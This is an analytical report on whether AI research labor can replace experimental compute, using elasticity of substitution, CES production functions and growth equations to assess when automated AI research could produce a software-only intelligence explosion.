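# Can AI Labor Replace Experimental Compute? The Substitution Assumption in Models of Automated AI Research

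## What AI research uses, and why the mix of inputs matters

AI research uses two main inputs, research labor and computing power (compute). Research labor is the thinking, planning and coding needed to find better ways to build AI systems. Compute comes from large numbers of specialized chips, which run experiments and train models. For most of the field's history, people supplied all the labor. AI systems now supply a growing part of it, and a company can copy an AI system far more easily than it can hire a scientist or build a data center.

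Forecasters need to know how far extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If a million AI researchers could manage with the chips that a few thousand people use today, research might speed up enormously, and each improvement might bring the next one sooner. If they mostly had to wait for those chips, the speed-up would be modest. Anyone who builds a model of automated AI research has to assume an answer, usually as a number that economists call the elasticity of substitution, and that choice largely determines the model's predictions.

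### From an idea to a released model

For example, a researcher at an AI company might suspect that its language model learns little from much of its training text, such as duplicated or garbled web pages, and that a filter could remove that text. The work so far is almost all labor, spent reading, looking through data and arguing with colleagues. Someone then writes the filter and a first test. The team trains two small models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered, and compares their scores. This uses some compute, though a tiny fraction of what a full model needs.

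If the filter helps, the team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, because a gain on a small model may shrink or vanish on a big one. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, cites his remark to explain why experiments use so much compute. Small tests can also hide the value of a technique that works on larger models. Training a model to reason at length before it answers is now standard practice, but it would plausibly have looked like a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019. The last tests may therefore be near-frontier experiments, meaning runs whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training run. After these tests, the company commits to the final training run, which produces the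 model it releases.

Every step of this path needs labor. People or AI systems write the code, work out why a run crashed, read the results and decide which ideas deserve a larger test. Compute is needed as soon as testing starts, and the amount rises steeply with the size of the model. Neither input is much use without the other. Karthik Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that researchers without compute cannot learn which of their ideas work, and that chips are idle until someone thinks of an experiment worth running.

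### How companies divide their computing power

An AI company must divide its chips among three uses. Experimental compute tests research ideas. Training compute goes into the final training run for a released model. Inference compute runs trained models, both for paying customers and for the company's own researchers, who use AI systems to do part of their work.

Companies rarely publish how much of their research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to final training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did this for three developers. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total R&D compute spending from documents both companies filed before going public in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of each final training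 run from the number of calculations it required, the rental price of chips and the share of the chips' capacity that such runs typically use.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

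These estimates are very uncertain. Hailuo 02 alone makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models the company's share would fall to roughly 12%. The percentages also measure spending, which is an imperfect guide to the amount of computation. Chips are idle more often during research, when jobs fail and engineers stop to debug, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

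Spending outside the final training runs covers experiments, but also synthetic data (training text that other models generate) and models that are never released. Nine-tenths of R&D spending is therefore an upper limit on OpenAI's experimental compute in 2024, and the true figure is unknown. Still, contrary to the popular picture, all three companies use most of their research chips for something other than training the next big model.

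More recent figures are available for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, including final training runs, and about $2.7 billion on inference. The R&D share has since grown. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of this went to serving customers. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Labor and compute have risen together, which makes it hard to tell from the outside how much each has contributed to progress.

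### Algorithmic efficiency

If the filter in the example above works, the company can reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this kind of progress. It is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when that compute halves. A developer can use the gain to save compute or to build a better model with the same amount.

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold per year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take 100 a year from now. The guess has an 80% range of 2 to 50 times per year, and the published estimates behind it run from 1.1 to 300. Researchers estimate this growth by tracking how much compute successive models needed to reach a chosen level of performance, or by fitting a statistical model to compute, performance and release date. Both methods are limited because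 developers often keep their training compute secret and because models soon score too high on existing tests for those tests to measure further progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used a slower rate, a doubling about every six months, or fourfold growth per year.

The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since better data may account for most of the efficiency gain. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew tenfold per year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar, and Epoch AI doubts that design changes could explain the difference. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, some of it generated by larger models. In an early case of a small model learning from a larger one, DistilBERT kept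 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But a developer had to train the larger model first, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute used elsewhere.

### How much of the research AI already does

The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how AI agents and people divide the work of AI research as of the end of November 2026. Agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

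Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making a small training program run as fast as possible. Its model achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This task is close to ideal for AI labor because the goal is clear, the model being trained is small, and an agent can make many attempts with little compute.

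Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate is one of a set of indicators that the company proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 12% share of compute and the 80% share of code measure different things, but the gap between them is about what one would expect if AI systems write most of the code while people still choose most of the experiments. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier.

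### The feedback loop, and what "software-only" holds fixed

Suppose AI systems come to do all of this work, including the choosing, and they discover a method that halves the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. The company can then train a more capable successor on the same chips, and if running each copy also takes less compute, it can run more copies. The successors do more and better research and find the next improvement. But researchers find the easy discoveries first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last.

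If research capacity grows faster than research difficulty, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before it. When this comes from better algorithms alone, with hardware unchanged, it is called a software-only intelligence explosion. An explosion requires continued acceleration, so a laboratory that automates its research, becomes five times as fast and stays at that speed has had a large one-time gain but not an explosion. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that an explosion is plausible and could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months.

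A "software-only" scenario holds the number and quality of chips fixed, but not how they are used. A company could move chips from serving customers to research, but based on Anthropic's 2026 figures, this would increase its R&D compute by only about half, and it could be done only once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 served Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, and Anthropic may not be able to reassign those chips. Automated researchers also run on chips, which are then unavailable for experiments.

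Forethought does not expect hardware to stay fixed in reality. It makes this assumption to isolate what software could do without new factories, which take years to build. This also matters for policy because many proposals for governing AI rely on counting chips or setting thresholds for training compute. Both would be much less effective if capabilities rose sharply on hardware that companies already own.

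### Where the two sides part

Skeptics argue that AI labor can't replace compute because ideas have to be tested on machines. A company with a thousand times the labor but the same chips would have a thousand times as many ideas and no more compute to test them. It couldn't simply run smaller tests, because their results can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that Epoch AI discusses at length, compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times as large. A lab that tested only at the smaller size would have seen about a quarter of the advantage. All of these runs were tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to modern models.

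Others reply that labor determines how much a company learns from each test. Better researchers can drop a hopeless idea before anyone tests it, catch a bug that would have ruined a week of computing, and answer a question with a small experiment where others would need a large one. Forethought adds that the loop reduces the compute that experiments need, since gains in training efficiency also apply to test runs. Some evidence suggests that AI judgment is improving in the required way. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. A model from November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time and one from April 2026 did so 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. Because Anthropic chose moments at which the human had done badly, the improvement between models is more informative than the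 percentages themselves.

A further experiment at Anthropic provides some evidence for both sides. The task was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, with success measured as the share of a performance gap that a method could close. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, which is very little for such a company. Abundant labor thus made a lot of progress with little compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and researchers could only have discovered that by using more compute.

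Few people hold either view in its pure form. Epoch AI's account leans toward strong compute bottlenecks but does not rule out an explosion, while Forethought accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow progress. They disagree about how many experiments ten times as much thinking can replace, and whether the next tenfold increase can replace as many again.

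## Leontief, CES and Cobb–Douglas: three ways to combine labor and compute

A production function is a formula that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs. Here the inputs are research labor (L) and experimental compute (K), and the output is research effort (F), the single quantity that drives growth in algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster can use the formula to address the dispute over compute bottlenecks numerically, for example by calculating how much research effort rises if labor rises a thousandfold and compute stays the same.

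Only proportions matter here, so we can choose units in which a company starts with K = 1, L = 1 and F = 1. An L of 10 then means ten times the original labor, and an F of 3 means research effort has tripled. Forecasters also usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both labor and compute doubles research effort. The choice of function then matters only when one input grows faster than the other.

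### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest cost, and chips become cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The company will shift toward compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it shifts: it is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by one percent. With w for the wage and r for the rental price of compute,

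σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(w/r)

If the price of compute halves relative to wages and σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill doubles relative to its payroll. If σ is 0.5, it uses 1.4 times as much, and the compute bill falls by about 30% relative to payroll. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much, and the split of spending doesn't change.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives examples from ordinary goods. Food is a poor substitute for other things, so when it was scarce people spent a larger share of their income on it. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, so spending moved toward them as they became plentiful.

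Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. These labels can mislead, because an extra researcher makes a company's chips more useful in both cases. The lower σ is, the faster the value of labor falls as labor becomes abundant. A 1% rise in labor relative to compute lowers the value of one more unit of labor, relative to one more unit of compute, by about 2% when σ is 0.5, but by only about 0.5% when σ is 2. This reading of the definition is more useful for automated research than one based on prices, because the question is what happens when labor becomes much more abundant.

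Many papers use the substitution parameter ρ instead, which carries the same information:

ρ = 1 − 1/σ, or equally σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

ρ is therefore negative when labor and compute are complements and positive when they are substitutes. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, a σ of 1 to ρ = 0, and a σ of 2 to ρ = 0.5.

### The general function and its special cases

Most of the debate uses a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, in which σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes:

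F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The compute share, γ, lies between 0 and 1. At the starting point, 1% more compute raises research effort by γ percent, and 1% more labor raises it by 1 − γ percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this function to AI companies. If a company minimizes its costs, they show, the function implies

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

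If we plot the logarithm of compute per worker against the logarithm of the wage relative to the price of compute, the slope of the line is σ. So an outsider can, in principle, estimate σ from what companies buy.

Setting σ to 0 gives the Leontief function, named after the economist Wassily Leontief. In the units chosen here, it is the smaller of the two inputs, F = min(K, L). Trammell and Korinek compare this case to bicycle frames and wheels, which are useful only in a ratio of one to two. AI research would look like this if every experiment took fixed amounts of chip time and researcher attention, and if nobody could learn anything without experiments. A company that started with labor and compute in balance would gain nothing from adding researchers, no matter how many or how good.

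At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the CES formula would require dividing by zero. But for very small ρ, K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln K, and likewise for L, so ln F approaches γ ln K + (1 − γ) ln L. The limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas tested on economic data from the late 1920s onward:

F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

Under Cobb–Douglas, every tenfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by the same factor. With γ = 0.5, that factor is the square root of ten, about 3.2. Adding labor always increases research effort, but research effort grows much more slowly than labor.

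When σ is above 1, each tenfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by more than the one before. With σ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the first multiplies it by 4.3, the second by 7.0 and the third by 8.8. Setting compute, K, to zero in that function still leaves a quarter of the original research effort, whereas any σ of 1 or less leaves none. A laboratory that could not run any experiments would probably not keep a quarter of its progress for long, which is a reason to doubt that σ stays well above 1 at every mix of labor and compute. This is weaker evidence about σ at the mixes companies use.

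### What more labor buys when compute is fixed

The table below shows research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, when compute stays at K = 1 and γ is 0.5. For example, with σ = 0.5 and ten times the labor, F = [0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−1)]^(−1) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

| Function | σ | ρ | 2× labor | 10× labor | 1,000× labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 0 | −∞ | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
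| CES | 0.5 | −1 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| CES | 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40× | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 0 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| CES | 2 | 0.5 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |

With a thousand times the labor, research effort either doubles or rises 266-fold, depending on σ. With twice the labor, every function except Leontief gives a gain of between 33% and 46%. With 10% more labor, the gains range from 4.8% to 4.9%, a difference too small to measure in a real laboratory. Companies have much experience only with small changes in labor, which barely distinguish these functions.

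This limits what a forecaster can learn by asking people in the field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. In principle, the three answers reveal σ. If progress is proportional to research effort, then under Cobb–Douglas the product of the two separate gains equals the combined gain (1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2). The product is smaller than the combined gain if labor and compute are complements (1.78 at σ = 0.5) and larger if they are substitutes (2.12 at σ = 2). But at ρ = −0.2 the product is 1.95, so managers would have to be accurate to within about 2% to distinguish this function from Cobb–Douglas. The two functions' outputs nevertheless differ threefold once labor has grown a thousandfold.

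Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely for AI research, and concludes that predictions within this range do not differ significantly until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the formula gives close predictions only for smaller increases in labor. With ten times the labor, research speeds up by a factor of 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0. With a thousand times the labor, the factors are 10 and 32, and with a hundred thousand times, they are 20 and 316. Whether the threefold gap at a thousand times the labor is significant depends on the question, but it means a year's research takes either about five weeks or less than two.

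Forethought's warning against the extrapolation itself is better supported. Economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. They often choose the CES function because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over the several orders of magnitude that automated research would involve. Trammell and Korinek add that the true elasticity may change with the mix of inputs, so σ could be high while labor is scarce and low once it is abundant, or the reverse. Even an accurate estimate of σ for today's laboratories would therefore leave the right-hand columns of the table uncertain.

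### The speed ceiling

The limits in the last column follow directly from the CES formula. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so the labor term drops out and only the compute term remains:

F → [γK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) × K

When ρ is negative and compute is fixed at K = 1, adding labor can raise research effort by at most a factor of γ^(1/ρ), the speed ceiling. Doubling compute would double this ceiling. When ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling because the labor term grows without limit.

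The ceiling may be close or very far away. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, it is 2, so a company is already at half its maximum before it adds any labor. With the same γ and ρ = −0.2, it is 32, and a company would need nearly 14,000 times its original labor to reach half its maximum. A ceiling that high would hardly affect the first years of automation, though each extra unit of labor would already be worth less than under Cobb–Douglas.

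The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ when σ is just below 1. In Forethought's calculations, which assume γ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4 at ρ = −0.5, 32 at −0.2, about 100 at −0.15 and 1,024 at −0.1. The last three correspond to σ between 0.83 and 0.91, so measuring σ to the nearest tenth would not be enough to tell whether unlimited AI labor could speed up research thirtyfold or a thousandfold.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the compute share γ, which Forethought treats as less important than ρ and fixes at 0.5. At σ = 0.7, the ceiling is 2.3 when γ is 0.7, 5.0 when γ is 0.5 and 16.6 when γ is 0.3. When γ is large, compute already contributes most of the research effort at the margin, so adding a lot of labor expands the less important input.

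Spending is a rough guide to the right value of γ. A company that minimizes its costs will shift money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues show that, with constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending then equals the percentage gain in research effort from one percent more of that input, which is how γ is defined at the starting point. If the company misjudges how much its chips and staff contribute, the share reflects only its beliefs about their contributions.

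Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, guessed that compute makes up 59% to 75% of AI companies' combined spending on labor and compute, with 67% as their central figure. Using 67% for γ in the ceiling formula, with ρ = −0.2, lowers Forethought's ceiling from 32 to about 7, and the ends of the range give 14 and 4. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.67 lowers the ceiling as much as changing ρ from −0.2 to about −0.35 would. Two forecasters who agree on how well labor replaces compute could therefore still disagree fourfold about the maximum speed of research if they choose different values of γ.

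### Substitution and the output elasticity of labor

People in this debate sometimes use "elasticity" for a different quantity, the output elasticity of labor, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when labor rises by one percent. At the starting point it equals 1 − γ in every CES function, whatever the value of σ, so the functions in the table give nearly the same results for small changes. Leontief is the exception because its slope changes abruptly at the balanced point.

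The value of σ determines how the output elasticity of labor changes as labor grows. With γ = 0.5, 1% more labor initially adds 0.5% to research effort. After a tenfold increase in labor, another 1% adds only 0.09% if σ is 0.5, still 0.5% under Cobb–Douglas, and 0.76% if σ is 2. Cunningham and colleagues likewise say that substitution controls how quickly the research benefit of more capable AI declines as experimental compute becomes the bottleneck.

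A low output elasticity of labor can easily be mistaken for a low elasticity of substitution. A thousand times the labor roughly doubles research effort both under Cobb–Douglas with a compute share of 0.9 and with σ = 0.5 and a compute share of 0.5. A further thousandfold increase would double research effort again under Cobb–Douglas but add almost nothing with σ = 0.5, where research effort is already close to its ceiling. Cobb–Douglas has no ceiling, but the gains from labor shrink as the compute share rises. At Ho and Whitfill's compute share of about two-thirds, a thousand times the labor gives ten times the research effort, compared with 32 times in the table.

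### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Extra labor may also add less than expected for reasons unrelated to compute. Ideas get harder to find, and a thousand researchers working in parallel will partly duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu give each effect its own parameter in their growth equation for algorithmic efficiency, outside the function F.

Ho and Whitfill summarize the effects in one number, the returns to R&D, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. A value below 1 means that progress gets harder faster than efficiency grows, which can happen even if labor is a perfect substitute for compute.

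Doubling both labor and compute doubles research effort whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ, so if progress less than doubles, the shortfall must come from harder ideas or duplicated work rather than limited substitution. The value of σ affects research effort only when the ratio of the inputs changes. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all grew about threefold per year, which implies returns of about 1. Because staff and compute grew at the same rate, any σ would give the same result, so the calculation provides no evidence about compute bottlenecks.

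### Replacing people is different from replacing experiments

So far L has stood for all research labor, whether people or AI systems supply it. But AI may be able to do some parts of a researcher's job and not others, and economists also describe this with an elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many tasks, of which AI can perform a share α. On those tasks, AI and human labor are perfect substitutes. People must do the remaining tasks. The tasks are complements, so plentiful work on some can't fully make up for a shortage on others. Tadepalli writes the elasticity between tasks as σ, but this report uses τ to avoid confusion.

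The model yields a CES function of "compute" and "labor" that closely resembles the one above. However, its compute is inference compute, the chips that run the AI researchers, and its labor is human labor only. Tadepalli points out that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model". The function describes how well AI can replace people, but not how well either can replace an experiment.

This model has a ceiling too. With H human researchers and unlimited AI labor, research capacity cannot exceed

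H / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − τ))

At the paper's baseline of τ = 0.61, the limit is about 6 times the human-only level when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90% of them. The limit grows without bound as further automation brings α closer to 1. The speed ceiling γ^(1/ρ) stays the same, because experiments still need chips.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions and got a software-only intelligence explosion in 49% of them. Knowing the elasticity exactly would have removed only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. That 2% applies to τ, in a model where experiments can never be the bottleneck, so it doesn't show that the substitution assumption hardly matters.

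There is also little evidence for τ. Tadepalli writes of the elasticity in his model that "no estimate of σ exists." He takes 0.61 from GATE, an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, and varies it between 0 and 0.83. He cites Whitfill and Wu's work on labor and experimental compute to justify the lower end, but acknowledges that it bears on his elasticity only indirectly.

Whitfill and Wu make the opposite simplification. They assume that AI can replace human researchers perfectly, add AI copies to the human staff to get total labor, and ask only how well that total can replace research compute. Combining the two models shows how much each leaves out. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and AI labor is so abundant that research labor reaches its limit of about 370 times the human-only level. With experimental compute fixed and a compute share of 0.5, research effort would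 rise about 8-fold if ρ is −0.2, but about 2-fold if ρ is −1 (σ = 0.5).

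## When the elasticity decides whether progress explodes

A production function gives research effort at one moment. An explosion unfolds over time, as research effort improves algorithms and better algorithms supply more AI labor. To describe this loop, Whitfill and Wu put the CES function into a growth equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

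The left-hand side is how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, rises, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ represents ideas getting harder to find, and λ represents duplicated work. Both effects lie outside the function F.

### Harder ideas, parallel work and AI labor

The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that, for a given research effort, efficiency's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(φ − 1). If φ is 1, the same effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If φ is 0.6, the growth rate from the same effort is 24% lower once efficiency has doubled and 60% lower once it has risen tenfold. If φ is above 1, the growth rate from the same effort rises as efficiency improves.

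The exponent λ measures how much researchers lose by working in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises the speed by only 41% if λ is 0.5. This loss applies to research effort as a whole, so it also affects a company that doubles both its staff and its chips.

AI labor enters the equation through L, which in Whitfill and Wu's model counts human researchers and AI copies alike. If one copy initially needs c units of inference compute, a company with K_inf of inference compute and H human researchers has a total labor of

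L = H + A × K_inf / c

Experimental compute, inference compute and human staff all stay fixed. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run each copy, so the number of copies rises in proportion to A. People soon make up a negligible share of total labor, L, which then grows as fast as A.

This step assumes that efficiency improves as fast for running models as for training them. Forethought uses a six-month doubling time for both, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and under four months for running. The estimate for running also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. The step also treats all progress as producing more copies, although the copies would become more capable too. Tadepalli objects that in a model of this kind, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT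 models.

### The three conditions

Suppose dA/dt is proportional to A^p, where A is efficiency. If p is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. Physical limits would prevent that, so the important prediction is continued acceleration.

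In the growth equation, p is φ + λε, where ε is the output elasticity of labor. A 1% rise in A raises A^φ by φ percent. It also raises labor by 1%, which raises research effort by ε percent and F^λ by λε percent. Cunningham and colleagues give the general rule that progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if a 1% rise in efficiency raises dA/dt by more than 1%, counting every path by which efficiency affects dA/dt.

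The elasticity of substitution determines what happens to ε as labor becomes abundant. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions from this.

| Elasticity of substitution | What happens to ε as labor grows | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | falls toward 0 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | stays at 1 − γ | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | rises toward 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort approaches the speed ceiling as AI labor grows, and further labor adds almost nothing. Progress can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find, which requires φ above 1. But if φ is above 1, a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this "fairly implausible", and the history of the field supports them. AI companies have multiplied their staff and compute year after year, yet Cunningham and colleagues describe the growth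 of algorithmic efficiency as smooth and steady. If φ were above 1, growth should have accelerated strongly. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where keeping progress steady has taken ever more research effort.

This strict condition depends on the further assumption that better algorithms supply more labor but don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they do reduce it, the fixed supply of compute supports more experiments, so labor outgrows effective compute by less and the ceiling rises over time.

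A σ above 1 removes the compute bottleneck, but ideas can still get harder to find and researchers can still duplicate each other's work. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, for example, p cannot exceed 0.9, so progress would slow down even if labor could replace every experiment.

When φ is below 1, we can state the conditions for an explosion in terms of the returns to R&D, r = λ/(1 − φ). If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r above 1. Under Cobb–Douglas, it requires r above 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if the compute share, γ, is one-half and 3 if it is two-thirds. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough. We therefore can't tell from an estimate of r whether an explosion will happen until we know which threshold applies.

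### A temporary acceleration

The conditions describe what happens once labor is extremely abundant. Before that, progress can accelerate for a while even if σ is below 1. Take λ = 1, φ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, with compute fixed at K = 1 and labor equal to A. Growth accelerates as long as 0.6 + ε is above 1, which means ε must be above 0.4. Since ε starts at 0.5 for every σ above zero, growth accelerates at first in all of these cases.

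If σ is below 1, ε then declines. It equals A^ρ / (1 + A^ρ), which falls to 0.4 when A = 1.5^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, A is 1.5^5, or 7.6, at that point. The table shows, for several values of σ, this turning point, the highest growth rate, and the point at which growth has fallen back to its starting rate.

| σ | ρ | Rise in A when growth peaks | Peak growth rate (start = 1) | Rise in A when growth is back at its starting rate |
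|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.6× | 1.05 | 6.8× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 7.6× | 1.11 | 61× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 58× | 1.22 | about 3,700× |
| 1 | 0 | never peaks | no limit | never |
| 2 | 0.5 | never peaks | no limit | never |

Even at ρ = −0.1, growth peaks at only 22% above its starting rate, after a 58-fold gain in efficiency. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency are so uncertain that an outside observer would struggle to detect such an acceleration, let alone tell whether it was temporary. When A has risen 7.6-fold, the growth rate is 1.11 times its starting level at ρ = −0.2, where growth is about to slow, and 1.22 times under Cobb–Douglas, where growth will keep accelerating indefinitely.

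Acceleration that never stops can also be slow. In the Cobb–Douglas case, p is only 1.1, so a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by just 26%. If efficiency initially doubles every six months, it becomes infinite in the model after about seven years. With σ = 2, this takes a little over two years.

The example is also sensitive to the compute share, γ. If γ is two-thirds, close to Ho and Whitfill's central estimate, ε starts at 0.33, below the required 0.4. Growth then slows from the first day if σ is 1 or less. With σ = 2, growth slows until efficiency has risen about 1.8-fold, then accelerates, so an early slowdown would not rule out a later explosion.

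A temporary acceleration can also have causes other than compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that occur when AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose training requires two processes, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. If AI cuts the first process's compute use by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the second, the second soon accounts for almost all of the total. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a low-level chip program that already runs at half of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

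### What a jump in labor does

In the example, labor grows only as fast as efficiency, but automation itself could add far more labor, much faster. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Since ε falls as labor grows, whatever the source of that labor, a sudden jump in labor immediately reduces how much further progress can accelerate.

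If labor jumps tenfold, growth is immediately past its peak at σ = 0.7 and at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.1, efficiency could rise another 5.8-fold before growth peaked, but the growth rate would increase by only about 4% more. A hundredfold jump in labor would push growth past its peak in this case too.

The jump in labor would still make research much faster. If labor rises a thousandfold at the moment of automation and ρ is −0.2, efficiency at first grows about ten times as fast as before. It still grows at six times the old rate after a tenfold gain, and three times the old rate after a hundredfold gain. If efficiency had been doubling every six months, the hundredfold gain would take about seven months instead of more than three years. For most purposes, the first year would be hard to distinguish from an explosion, but it would not be one, because growth slows throughout.

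The jump in labor may also be smaller than the number of AI copies suggests. Forethought points out that the first systems to fully automate research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and most of the growth in labor would come later, as efficiency improved.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

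Most of the numerical evidence on r comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The simplest method they discuss divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They also fit a version of the growth equation that allows for random variation in progress. For four areas of software, they took efficiency gains from earlier studies and measured research input by the number of authors publishing on the subject.

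| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

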